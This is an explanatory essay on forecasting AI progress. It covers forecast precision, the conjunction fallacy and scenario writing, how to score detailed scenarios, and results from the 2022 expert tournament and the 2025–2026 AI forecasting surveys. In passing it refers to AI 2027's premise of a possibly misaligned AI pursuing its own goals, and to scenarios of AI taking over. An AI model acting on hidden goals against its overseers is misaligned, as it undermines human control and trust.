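niplav (2023), in *Precision of Sets of Forecasts*, objects to rounding as a test. A forecast of 75% moves up to 83% with three bins, and if the event happens the forecaster gets a better score through luck. Very coarse rounding also pushes everything towards 50%, which improves the scores of people who do worse than chance. niplav's alternative is to add random noise to the forecasts and see how much it takes to make the score noticeably worse, although what counts as "noticeably" is an arbitrary choice. Lucky improvements mostly cancel out in large datasets, as niplav acknowledges, so the objection is more serious for small collections of forecasts than for this one.

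### From 76 days to many years

On average, the volunteers made their forecasts 76 days before the question closed. Friedman and colleagues grouped the forecasts by how far ahead they were made and found similar results for shorter and longer ones, but the tournament had no questions that took several years to resolve. A forecast of AGI by 2040 covers a period about 65 times as long as the average forecast in the study.

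Muehlhauser reproduces a chart from the project's unpublished annual report that shows how often people were on the right side of 50% at slightly longer distances. About 375 days before a question closed, ordinary forecasters were no better than chance. Superforecasters were much better than chance, and about as accurate as they were at 125 days. He thought their accuracy might decline "fairly slowly" beyond a year, but the data don't extend that far. If ordinary forecasters do no better than chance a year ahead, the second digit of their probabilities for 2040 is unlikely to be informative.

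All the volunteers answered in percentages, which the researchers then rounded by computer. The researchers didn't randomly assign some people to answer in words and others in numbers. The results show that rounding the forecasts lost information, but not that asking for a finer number makes people think more carefully, or that an AI forecaster who switches from "unlikely" to 12% becomes more accurate. Friedman and colleagues defend the design by arguing that nobody can score a phrase like "high confidence" without first deciding what number it stands for.

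Tetlock's 25-year forecasts can't fill the gap, because his forecasters had to choose from eleven probabilities, from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points. Some complained that the scale was too coarse for rare events, and he told them to answer zero if they thought the chance was closer to zero than to 10%. Zeros made up 65% of all answers. Someone who believed there was a 4% chance of a new nuclear power had to answer 0%, which adds only 0.0016 to the expected Brier score but makes the logarithmic score minus infinity if the event happens. The researchers replaced every zero with 1% to avoid this. At 76 days, the superforecasters' precision improved their accuracy most at these small probabilities, which the 25-year forecasts did not record.

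## Experiments on detailed stories: when detail misleads and when it helps

Adding a detail to a story changes the event a forecaster is predicting, because one more thing has to happen, whereas rounding a probability leaves the event the same. Critics of detailed AI scenarios often argue that they mislead people, because each added detail makes the whole story less likely to come true but makes it seem more likely. The claim about probability is correct, and experiments support the claim about people, but whether scenarios mislead also depends on what readers use them for.

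### Multiplying the details

The conjunction rule is a basic law of probability. Two things can't both happen more often than either one happens, so

P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

If ten details each have an 80% chance and are independent, the chance that all ten come true is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. With 53 details, the number in one reader's tracker of *AI 2027*, the chance is 0.8⁵³, or about one in 137,000.

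The details of a good story are rarely independent, because earlier events make later ones more likely. The general formula is

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

In an invented example, AI progress over the next few years is either fast (a 75% chance) or slow (25%). Every detail in a scenario has a 98% chance of coming true if progress is fast and a 26% chance if it is slow. Each detail still has an 80% chance overall, since 0.75 × 0.98 + 0.25 × 0.26 = 0.80, but the chance that they all come true is very different:

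| Number of details | All true, if independent | All true, if they share a cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 5 | 33% | 68% |
| 10 | 11% | 61% |
| 53 | Less than 0.001% | 26% |

Connections between details can also make a story less likely, as when two countries sign a treaty in one chapter and break it in the next. Ten details at 80% each can have a joint probability anywhere from zero to 80%, depending on how they are connected. Adding a detail can never raise that probability, but a detail that the rest of the story already implies does not lower it.

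### Linda, Poland and heart attacks

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, tested whether people's judgments follow the conjunction rule. They described Linda, an outspoken woman of 31 who had studied philosophy and, as a student, cared deeply about discrimination. They asked 142 undergraduates whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. Of the students, 85% chose the feminist bank teller, which can't be the more likely option because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Tversky and Kahneman called this error the conjunction fallacy.

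Perhaps the students took "bank teller" to mean one who wasn't a feminist. Tversky and Kahneman tested this by changing the plain option to "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", but 57% of a new group still rated the feminist bank teller as more likely. When students chose which of the original statements to bet on for $10, 56% bet on the feminist bank teller. Even among 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, 36% made the error on a rating scale.

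Some psychologists still attribute such results to the wording, since "probable" in ordinary speech can mean something like "plausible". But a betting game that avoided the word gave a similar result. Students could win $25 if their chosen sequence of colours came up during 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. One sequence was made by adding a green to the start of another, so it could win only if the shorter one did too. Its mix of colours was closer to the die's, and 65% of those playing for real money chose it.

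Expertise didn't prevent this error either. Tversky and Kahneman asked 103 physicians to rank, by likelihood, the symptoms that a patient with a blood clot in the lung might have. On average, 91% ranked an unusual symptom combined with a typical one above the unusual symptom alone.

The experiment closest to AI forecasting took place in July 1982 at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, with 115 participants, mostly professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the US and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the chance of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations in 1983. The average estimates (geometric means) were 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together. The forecasters also put the chance of a 30% fall in American oil consumption at 0.22%, but at 0.36%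 when the question included a dramatic rise in oil prices.

Each forecaster saw only one version, so nobody could have read "suspension" as "suspension without an invasion", as the LessWrong essay *Conjunction Fallacy* points out. For the same reason, no forecaster contradicted themselves. At least one of the averages must be wrong, and it could be the 0.14%. Forecasters who hadn't thought of Poland may have put the chance of a suspension too low, in which case the longer version reminded its readers of a possibility they should have considered anyway.

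Details persuade people most when they supply a cause. Tversky and Kahneman told students that Mr F. had been picked at random for a health survey of men, and asked whether it was more probable that he had had a heart attack, or that he had had one and was over 55. Of the students, 58% chose the longer statement. The share fell to 29% when the longer statement said instead that another man, Mr G., was over 55. In another test, students thought it more likely that a suspect had killed an employee "to prevent him from talking to the police" than that he had killed one at all. Adding a motive raised the estimate most when the motive was plausible but hadn't already come to mind. Scenario writers look for that kind of cause, which suggests that better-written scenarios will mislead readers more about how probable they are.

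Stories also favour plans that succeed. A plan with ten steps, each with a 90% chance of working, fails 65% of the time, but it can fail in many ways, each unlikely, while success makes one smooth story. Tversky and Kahneman thought scenarios were useful for stimulating the imagination, showing that an outcome is feasible and setting limits on its probability, but potentially "highly misleading" as the main way to estimate that probability.

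### Unpacking and fault trees

The Poland example joins events with "and". People make a related mistake with "or", when a description lists the different ways an event could happen. In *Support Theory* (1994), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler argue that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so "unpacking" an event into a fuller description raises the probability they give it. For example, people give a higher probability that someone died of "heart disease, cancer, or other natural causes" than of "natural causes", although the two mean the same thing.

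To rule out the possibility that people took the mention of cancer as a hint, Tversky and Koehler asked people to estimate the percentage of couples with as many children as the last digit of their own phone number. The researchers hadn't chosen the digits, but the average estimates for the different digits still added up to more than 100%. Tversky and Koehler also found the effect in physicians.

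Sometimes the error goes the other way. When one group estimates the chance that alcohol has a lower freezing point than gasoline, and another estimates the chance that gasoline has the lower one, the two groups' average answers add up to less than 100%.

*Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978), an older experiment, tested what happens when a list leaves something out. It used diagrams of the reasons a car might fail to start. The full diagram had seven branches, including a flat battery, a faulty fuel system, vandalism and "all other problems". Experienced mechanics imagined 100 cars that wouldn't start and divided them among the branches. Other mechanics got a diagram with three branches missing. The cases from those branches belonged under "all other problems", but that branch grew only half as much as it should have. People who weren't mechanics did much worse.

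Like an incomplete diagram, a set of AI scenarios omits some possibilities. If a report describes four futures, its readers will probably give too little probability to any others. One remedy is to spell out specific possibilities in the neglected category too. In one experiment, 32 men with experience of planning searches considered a fictional missing-person case. Those who first considered five ways the person could have left the search area gave a higher probability that the person was outside it than those who first considered specific possibilities inside it.

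These experiments show that people give different estimates for the same event when it is described differently, but they don't show which estimate is better. People may overlook real possibilities when the description is short, and give small possibilities too much weight when it is long. Testing which estimate is better requires forecasts that can be scored against actual outcomes.

### Tetlock's scenario exercises

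Tetlock had such forecasts from his long study of political experts, which he reports in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). He divided the experts into "foxes", who draw on many ideas and doubt grand theories, and "hedgehogs", who apply one big idea to everything, and found that the foxes were better forecasters. Toward the end of the book, he tests a method that consultants sell as a cure for overconfidence. In a passage quoted on Econlib (2006), he describes how the consultants get clients to imagine a wide range of futures and write a full story about what might lead to each.

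Around the time of Quebec's referendum on independence, Tetlock asked experts whether Canada would break up. Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, explains that when the question was simple, their probabilities added up to 1.0, as they should. When Tetlock divided the outcomes into scenarios with different election results, referendum results, economic conditions and levels of bitterness, the probabilities added up to 1.58 on average. The foxes' added up to 2.09, apparently because they were the most willing to take each story seriously.

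Tetlock then had the experts adjust their numbers until they added up to 1, but this doesn't remove the distortion. Suppose an expert starts with a 20% chance of a break-up and an 80% chance that the country stays together. After reading scenarios that are more vivid for a break-up, the expert gives the various break-ups a total of 90% and the other outcomes a total of 68%. Dividing both by 1.58 makes them add up to 100%, but the chance of a break-up is now 57% instead of 20%.

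According to Collins, the branching and adjusting together reduced the foxes' accuracy to the hedgehogs' level. In *Expert Political Judgment*, a chapter-by-chapter review, LeCompte describes the evidence of lost accuracy as limited. LeCompte also reports that the sums got worse as the scenarios became more detailed, especially for stories about change rather than stories in which things stayed the same. Stories about transformative AI are nearly all about change. The hedgehogs mostly went back to their original forecasts, so the exercise did little for the people it was meant to help.

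Experts tend to remember their old forecasts as more accurate than they were. When Tetlock had them imagine how the past could have gone differently, the one benefit was that their memories moved part of the way back to what they had actually predicted. But they also gave the alternative pasts probabilities that added up to far more than 100%.

### When splitting an estimate helps

People make fewer mistakes when they can see how the parts fit together. Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had also had one. Then they changed the questions slightly:

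| Version of the questions | Share who gave the combined group a higher number |
|---|---|
| Original, in percentages | 65% |
| Also ask what percentage are over 55 | 31% |
| Ask for numbers out of 100 men | 25% |
| Both changes | 11% |

The students still had to split a group into parts, but the new questions made it obvious that the men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack were only some of the men in each group. A scenario writer could do something similar by imagining 100 futures and counting how many contain each event, then how many contain several together.

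Short training can teach the same habits. The Good Judgment Project, a research team co-led by Tetlock that competed in a forecasting tournament, trained some of its volunteers in probability and others in scenario development, for less than an hour a year. The scenario group learned to consider more possible futures and to make the probabilities of all outcomes add up to 100%. In *Better forecasting*, Collins calls the project's training a rare case in which teaching people about their biases improved their decisions. Since the scenario lessons combined storytelling with rules for avoiding its usual errors, their results can't show the effect of storytelling alone.

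Splitting a quantity into factors helps when the parts are much easier to estimate than the whole. Suppose someone multiplies three independent guesses, each of which is typically too high or too low by a factor of 2. The errors partly cancel, and the product is typically off by a factor of

2^√3 ≈ 3.3

Splitting a problem into parts and estimating each part helps a lot when a direct guess would have been off by a factor of 10, but makes the answer worse when the guess would have been off by a factor of only 2. A forecaster who knows very little about how much computing power AI companies will have in 2035 might therefore do better by estimating the number of chips and the performance of each chip. Splitting would not help in forecasting next month's figure for a steady trend.

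### Too many steps

People who know about the conjunction rule can make the opposite mistake. They list many steps that must happen before some outcome, give each a modest probability, and multiply these to get a probability that is much too low.

A forecaster might think AI must pass six milestones to be able to run a whole software company by 2035, and give each one a 60% chance. The product is 0.6⁶, or about 5%. But the forecaster judged each milestone without assuming that any of the others had been passed. If AI has passed the first, it is probably improving quickly, which makes the second more likely. If each probability instead assumes that the earlier milestones have been passed, the six might be 60%, 75%, 85%, 90%, 95% and 95%, and their product is about 31%.

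Multiplying the probabilities of the steps also leaves out the chance that AI skips a step or gets to the same result by another route. People are also reluctant to give probabilities near 0% or 100%. Someone who never goes above 99% can reduce any plan with 100 steps to 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, even if every step is practically certain. Someone who never goes below 1% and considers 100 independent ways for a disaster to happen will get at least a 63% chance of disaster.

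A forecaster can therefore push a probability down by listing necessary steps, or up by listing possible routes. Estimating it both ways, and also guessing it directly, shows how much the answer depends on the method. If the three numbers differ greatly, the forecaster should find out which step or route is responsible before trusting any of them.

### What writing the story can reveal

A forecast can also be too vague. In Tversky and Kahneman's example, "6% to 9%" may be a more valuable forecast of inflation than "3% to 12%", although the wider range is more likely to be right. They describe a good forecast as a compromise between being informative and being right.

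Scenario writers also claim that writing out the details exposes mistakes. AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (October 2025) proposes that anyone recommending a policy test it by trying to write a plausible story in which it makes the world better, asking at each point what happens next and whether everyone is acting in their own interests.

The team's best example comes from writing a scenario in which the US and China agree to pause AI development before either has a superhuman coder. The writers realized that a robust agreement would need ways for each country to check the other, and that much of the technology for this didn't exist. They went back to an earlier point in the story and added a crash programme to develop it, and they also changed their policy priorities. A one-line recommendation such as "negotiate a pause" could have hidden this gap.

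Other examples are less decisive. The team argues that a law making AI companies liable for harm would do little in the world of *AI 2027*, where OpenBrain must choose between trusting an AI that might be misaligned and letting a Chinese rival overtake it. But liability could matter a lot if the main danger were criminals using AI. The team accepts this and thinks arguing about which future is more plausible is part of the point. Its question about self-interest also has limits. One reader objected that leaders such as Donald Trump don't reliably act in their country's interest, so a story in which everyone behaves rationally may be less realistic.

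Passing the test shows only that a policy could work in one imagined world. The team compares this to requiring a blueprint from a builder, which rules out some bad bids but doesn't prove that the best-drawn one should win. It also lists drawbacks of its method. Readers may argue about unimportant details, writers may become too confident in a story they have spent months on, and both may prepare only for that story. The team suggests writing several scenarios with different starting points.

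Governments use sets of scenarios in this way. The UK Government Office for Science says in *AI Scenarios 2030* that departments have used its earlier scenarios, first developed in 2023, to stress-test policies. According to Axios' *A new science of prediction* (2020), the futurist Herman Kahn thought imagined nuclear wars could provide "ersatz experience", because there had been no nuclear war between two armed powers to learn from. These are reasons to expect scenarios to help, but none of them measures whether decisions improved.

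Defenders of scenarios also value them as a way to communicate. Many people who hear that AI might take over the world want to know how, and they can't learn that from a list of uncertain variables. A story describes one of the many futures that the writer considers plausible. But its vividness makes it seem more likely as well as easier to follow, and one example doesn't show how widely the possibilities vary. LeCompte reports Tetlock's concern that the public treats detail in a scenario as a sign of quality, although more detail may go with lower accuracy.

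### One path or a cloud

Some forecasters refuse to write scenarios for this reason. They see many possible futures, which get harder to describe the further ahead they look, and they worry that writing about only one would make them seem confident in a view they don't hold.

Scenario writers reply that they also think many futures are possible. They write out one because a specific story makes it easier to see where two people disagree. Someone who expects AI to gain power gradually and peacefully may find, when they write out the steps, that one in the middle makes no sense. If every step makes sense to the writer, a critic can still point to the one they doubt. The workshops that followed Kokotajlo's 2021 story used scenarios in this way.

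Both sides could be right about different uses. A single detailed storyline is useful for finding errors in a forecaster's reasoning, but a range of possible outcomes better describes what the forecaster expects. The range still needs probabilities, or no outcome could show that it was wrong. "Many things could happen by 2050" leaves out whether the forecaster gives human extinction a 1% or a 40% chance.

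The cloud soon contains too many paths to write out. Naik suggested dividing the future into periods of 10 to 15 years and writing several scenarios from each outcome of the previous period. With three outcomes per period, four periods produce 3⁴, or 81, paths. Some merge, because slow progress followed by fast progress can lead to the same place as the reverse. Even so, a writer has to choose a few, and the remaining probability belongs to futures nobody has described.

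### Scoring a detailed scenario

A grader who treats *AI 2027* as a single event will mark it wrong as soon as one detail fails. A scenario with 52 of 53 details right would then get the same verdict as one with only three right. It is fairer to score the claims separately or measure how close they came to what happened.

Scoring claims separately avoids multiplying their probabilities. If 53 claims each have an 80% chance, the expected number correct is about 42 (53 × 0.8), whether or not the claims are independent. Dependence changes how far the total is likely to fall from 42. If the claims are independent, the total will usually be between 36 and 48. If they all depend on whether AI progress is fast, as in the earlier example, it will usually be about 52 or about 14. One good result is therefore much weaker evidence of skill than it would be if the claims were independent, and one bad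 result is weaker evidence of failure.

Graders should also take into account the author's confidence in each claim. Lifland thought there was perhaps a 10% to 20% chance that AIs would develop the particular goal they have in *AI 2027*. If a grader treats that goal as a firm prediction and it turns out wrong, it gets the worst possible Brier score, 1. With a stated probability of 15%, the score is 0.15², or about 0.02. Percentages would be awkward in the middle of a story, but authors can put them in footnotes.

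When claims in a forecast depend on earlier ones, one mistake can cause many misses. If no superhuman coder arrives, every later claim about what its successors do will fail too. Counting each of these failures separately penalizes the same mistake many times, but leaving them out hides how much of the story depended on the first claim. A grader can report totals with and without them.

For numerical claims, the grader can compare the scenario's error with the error of a simple rival, such as a forecast that nothing will change:

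skill = 1 − (scenario's error / rival's error)

A perfect forecast scores 1, one that only matches the rival scores 0, and one that does worse scores below 0. Two forecasts from earlier cases show how this works: the 1972 forecast of carbon dioxide in 2000, and *AI 2027*'s prediction that AI's score would rise from 72% to 85% on SWE-bench Verified, the test of fixing software bugs.

| Forecast | Its error | Error if nothing had changed | Skill |
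|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide: 380 parts per million, against a true 370 | 10 | 43 | 0.77 |
| SWE-bench Verified: 85%, against the authors' figure of 74.5% | 10.5 | 2.5 | −3.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified: 85%, against the higher figure of 80% | 5 | 8 | 0.38 |

The last two rows cover the same prediction and the same AI model, and apparently differ only in how many attempts the model made at each bug. A grader who measures closeness therefore still needs resolution criteria. The choice of rival forecast matters too. Carbon dioxide was already rising in 1972, so a forecast of no change is easy to beat, and one that extended the existing trend would be harder.

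## Expert forecasts of AI progress, scored: the 2022 tournament and the 2025 survey

A list of questions with numerical answers is much easier to score than a story. Two large sets of such forecasts about AI can now be scored. In 2022, 169 people took part in a forecasting tournament, and at the end of 2024, 421 people answered an online survey about 2025. Tournament participants expected much less AI progress than happened. The survey's respondents came close on most tests of AI's abilities but expected only about half the revenue that AI companies earned.

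### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. About half of the participants were superforecasters and the rest were experts in the tournament's subjects: AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. They answered 172 questions, which ranged from test scores within a few years to threats to humanity by 2100. According to the institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, they went through four stages of discussion. The organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and written reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

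By mid-2025, 38 questions had resolved. Four of them were about how well AI would do on a test or in a contest. The table shows the probability each group had given to the actual result.

| Test or contest | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU, multiple-choice questions on academic subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
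| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad, reached in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts' probabilities were two to four times as high as the superforecasters' on every question. If the four results were independent, multiplying the ratios would make them about 65 times as likely under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. But all four depended on language models improving faster than people expected. If that was a single surprise, the results were only about three times as likely under the experts' forecasts.

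Climate technology, unlike AI, progressed more slowly than forecast. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The experts had expected more change than the superforecasters in both fields, so they were more accurate about AI and less accurate about these two climate technologies.

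Over all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from chance. The two groups were both far more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public.

However, individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, which favours the rule of no change. Suppose ten independent events each have a 3% chance of happening. There is a 74% chance (0.97¹⁰) that none of them happens, in which case someone who gave each event 0% will score better than someone who gave the correct 3%. The 0% forecasts will score worse only if at least one of the events happens.

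Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, like moving from the middle of the group to about the 84th percentile. There was weak evidence that the median beat a forecast of no change, but it did not beat one that extended the trend. A median can't correct an error that most of the group shares, such as the superforecasters' doubts about the Olympiad.

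Experts have continued to underestimate some kinds of progress. In a later survey, the median expert expected the best AI to score 14% on the hard part of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* calls this a substantial underestimate, based on results published soon after the survey closed. Superforecasters seem to have learned more from their mistakes. In the spring of 2026, they expected AI to do eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, while the institute's median expert expected this by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2037.

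### Short-run accuracy and risk by 2100

The organisers had hoped to use the early results to judge the later forecasts, such as those of human extinction by 2100, which can't be checked for decades. If the most accurate people on the early questions had mostly given low estimates of the risk, or mostly high ones, that would have been a reason to trust their estimates. But the institute found that correlations between accuracy and estimates of various long-term risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

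This result rules out only a strong relationship. A score on 38 questions reflects luck as well as skill, and luck hides part of any real correlation. In an invented example, half of the variation in scores comes from skill, and skill has a correlation of 0.2 with estimates of risk. The correlation between scores and estimates would then be

0.2 × √0.5 ≈ 0.14

With 169 people, chance alone produces correlations of up to about 0.15 in either direction, so the organisers would probably miss this one. A true correlation of 0.6 would appear as about 0.42, which they would almost certainly notice.

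The early questions may also test the wrong skill. Predicting a 2024 benchmark score requires a good sense of trends, but a forecast of whether AI will escape human control depends on arguments about goals, power and politics that no resolved question has tested.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that experts were more worried than superforecasters about the long term, especially about AI, and that four months of discussion barely moved either side. People who were very worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. They also overestimated how worried other participants were. The researchers suggest that people look for evidence that supports their views when there is little risk of an embarrassing result.

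That may be true, but people can also agree about the next three years for good reasons and still disagree about what follows. The sceptic who expected the same events as *AI 2027* until the start of 2027 is an example. The mistaken guesses about other participants are better evidence of bias, because participants could have checked by asking one another.

Another 134 questions remain open. The next group, due in 2030, includes the Nick Bostrom question on AGI, the labor force participation rate in rich countries, and the share of American GDP that comes from software and information services. These will test forecasts made eight years ahead, but will provide little evidence about the accuracy of forecasts for 2100.

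### Scoring forecasts against other forecasts

Forecasters have little reason to work hard on a question that will resolve after they retire. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, propose giving them faster feedback through "reciprocal scoring". Organisers randomly divide very accurate forecasters into separate teams and ask each team to predict the median of the other team's forecasts. The teams learn their scores in days, even on a question such as whether an engineered pandemic will happen within 25 years. The method also works for questions that will never have a factual answer, such as which explanation is the most insightful.

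Scoring each team on how well it predicts the other's median is meant to make honest work the best strategy. Suppose team A studies the evidence and concludes that the chance of an event is 8%. If it expects team B, which has similar people and the same evidence, to work just as carefully, its best prediction of B's median is close to 8%. The same reasoning applies to team B, so neither team can expect a better score by changing its answer alone.

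The main weakness is that each team is predicting the other's forecast, and both could be wrong. If everyone answered 50% without thinking, everyone would get a perfect score, and so would teams that had secretly agreed on a number. Organisers therefore have to prevent collusion and discourage lazy guessing. Even honest teams can make the same mistake. If two teams of superforecasters had predicted each other's forecasts of the Olympiad result and both had settled on 2.3%, each would have had an error of zero, but their Brier score against what happened would have been (0.023 − 1)², or about 0.95, close to the worst possible.

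Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock call the method a "silver standard" and say organisers should trust it only where it makes forecasts less noisy or less biased, or helps predict real outcomes. The two kinds of score agree closely over short horizons, but nobody can yet check whether they do over 25 years.

Predictions of other people's opinions are also easy to misread. Suppose a panel will vote in 2030 on whether AI progress has been fast, and everyone now puts the chance of fast progress at 30%. By 2030 the answer will probably be clear, so about 95% of the panel will vote "fast" if it was and 5% if it was not. The median forecast of the share voting "fast" should then be 5%, even though everyone thinks the probability is 30%. The Forecasting Research Institute confused these two quantities when it launched its expert panel, and revised its text after critics, including titotal, explained the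 error. Readers discuss the correction in the comments on the institute's *Introducing LEAP*.

### The 2025 survey

AI Digest, a website that explains AI to the public, ran a survey with members of the AI Futures Project from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. It asked for predictions about AI at the end of 2025. Five questions were about benchmark scores, four about OpenAI's ratings of how dangerous its models could be, one about revenue and one about public opinion. OpenAI announced its o3 model during the survey, so Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025), in *AI 2025 Forecasts*, could compare answers from before and after.

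Most respondents found the survey through AI Digest's newsletter or social media. Half of them expected AI to surpass people at every cognitive task by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that this would lead to something as bad as human extinction. (Epoch AI leaves out the word "cognitive" in its analysis of the survey, which would make the milestone much harder because it would include physical work.)

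The table compares the median forecasts with the outcomes. The last column gives the skill score used in the carbon dioxide example, with "no change" as the rival forecast. A score of 1 is perfect, and a score below 0 is worse than the rival forecast.

| Question | Level when asked | Median forecast | Outcome | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, AI research tasks (1 is an expert's solution) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.94 |
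| SWE-bench Verified, fixing software bugs | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.73 |
| Cybench, hacking contests | 35% | 62% | 82% | 0.57 |
| OSWorld, basic computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 0.74 |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 0.98 |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 0.44 |
| Americans who call computers or technology the country's biggest problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | −6.9 |

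The combined median forecast for FrontierMath was nearly perfect, but partly by accident, because early and late errors largely cancelled. The best score was 2% when the survey opened, and the median of forecasts made before OpenAI reported 24% for o3 was about 30 points too low. The median of later forecasts was about 10 points too high.

For SWE-bench Verified, the skill score depends on the starting point. OpenAI reported 71.7% for o3, but it let the model make five attempts and counted the best. The survey's rules specified in advance that only one attempt was allowed, a point *AI 2027* had left open. With 71.7% as the starting point, the forecast's skill score falls from 0.73 to 0.23. Some respondents expected rapid progress because companies compete on this benchmark. Epoch AI found no clear reason why the score stopped near 81%. In its own tests, 87% of the problems have been solved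 by at least one model.

Respondents also considered companies' incentives when forecasting Cybench scores, and in this case that made their forecasts too low. They expected companies to avoid publishing results that made their models look dangerous. They also started from the survey's outdated best score of 35%, when a US government institute had already measured 45%.

The OSWorld result shows that even a forecast of a number can be hard to score. Epoch AI first gave the outcome as 66.3% and later changed it to 72.6%, which doubled the forecast's error. The benchmark's developers had changed most of its tasks in July 2025, and about a tenth of the tasks rely on live websites.

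### Revenue, danger ratings and public concern

About half of the error on revenue came from another outdated figure. The survey's starting point of $4.7 billion used OpenAI's revenue in August 2024, but by the end of that year the three companies' combined revenue rate was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast of $16 billion was 3.4 times the survey's starting point, and the same growth from the correct starting point would have given about $22 billion. The rest of the error came from revenue growth itself, which was 4.8 times in a year, faster than forecast. Epoch AI considers this growth the more important cause, because many respondents said they assumed revenue would only double or triple.

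Ajeya Cotra, who came third among the more than 400 people on the leaderboard, made the same mistake. She reports on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that she predicted $17 billion after misreading the question as asking for total revenue in 2025. Her figure happened to be close to that total.

The danger ratings were hard to score because OpenAI changed its rating system in April 2025. Respondents had given a 60% chance that it would raise its rating for hacking and a 65% chance that it would raise its rating for models acting on their own, and it raised both. They gave a 30% chance to a higher rating for biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, because they doubted that AI could give non-experts much help. In May, Binksmith and colleagues expected to leave this question unresolved, but it later resolved "yes". Epoch AI thinks a later model, GPT-5.2, met the original standard. A fourth question,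 on persuasion, could not be resolved because OpenAI had dropped the category.

The group's average Brier score on the first two questions is 0.14, much better than the 0.25 from always forecasting 50%. Including the weapons question raises the average to 0.26, slightly worse than 0.25. Whether the group beat that baseline on the danger questions therefore depends on one judgment about how to apply a discarded rating system.

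Public concern about technology rose by far less than respondents expected. Some who gave figures above 5% thought AI would cause job losses that people would notice, or that worries about its safety would spread.

Many respondents also gave a range that they were 80% sure contained the outcome. Across the seven questions in the table, about 77% of the ranges contained it, which suggests that people judged their own uncertainty well overall, though the share was 87% for SWE-bench Verified and 58% for revenue. Since everyone forecast the same seven outcomes, the 906 ranges amount to only seven tests.

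### Precise questions and accurate answers

Neither project can show that precise questions make people more accurate, because neither asked anyone a vaguer version for comparison. The questions on AI benchmarks were equally precise in both, but the tournament's forecasters did badly on them and the survey's respondents did well. The survey looked only one year ahead, and its respondents had seen two more years of rapid progress. They were also unusually optimistic about the speed of AI, which makes forecasts more accurate when progress is fast.

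Epoch AI could trace much of the revenue error to one outdated number because respondents had predicted an amount and a date. A vaguer prediction, such as "AI revenue will grow strongly", would have come true without revealing the outdated number.

Respondents overestimated some outcomes and underestimated others because they relied on different assumptions for each question. They assumed that revenue would keep growing at its old pace, that companies would hide their hacking scores, and that the public would notice AI as much as the respondents did. A forecaster whose only lesson from the tournament was to expect faster change would have forecast public concern even less accurately. Epoch AI thinks better data on AI's real-world effects would help, since respondents had more high-quality data on benchmarks than on anything else.

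The survey was no better than the tournament at showing whose long-run views to trust. Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 scored about the same as those who expected it later. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, which announces the next survey, says that accurate benchmark forecasts would "naively" suggest that human-level AI was on track for 2030. But some of those with later dates, like Ege Erdil, expect AI to do well on benchmarks long before it can replace workers.

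Among the AI Futures Project's staff, Jonas Vollmer came 10th, Thomas Larsen 16th and Daniel Kokotajlo 41st out of 413. Kokotajlo ranked eighth among the 138 people who answered before o3 came out. Eli Lifland stayed off the public ranking because he had chosen the scoring method and decided how the questions resolved.

### The 2026 round

The second survey, which covered benchmarks, revenue, uplift and public opinion, closed on 25 January 2026. Its final results are due after the end of the year. Cotra published forecasts for many of the same quantities, and Manifold opened betting markets using the survey's wording, so readers can see how some early expectations have held up.

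The largest miss so far is on Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath. Early in the year, Manifold's *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score* put most of the probability on scores between 50% and 80%, and only 4% on 90% or more. By mid-June another market, Manifold's *What will happen in 2026 related to AI?*, gave a 98.9% chance of a score of at least 80%. In September, QbitAI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a revised version. The market's rules accept a revised version if it is about as difficult as the original.

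Cotra's revenue forecast looks closer. The median for the same three companies was $110 billion a year by December, with a 20% chance of less than $60 billion. OpenAI and Anthropic together had reached about $60 billion by May, roughly double the three companies' total the previous December. To reach $110 billion, they had to grow another 1.8 times in seven months, a slower pace than in the previous five.

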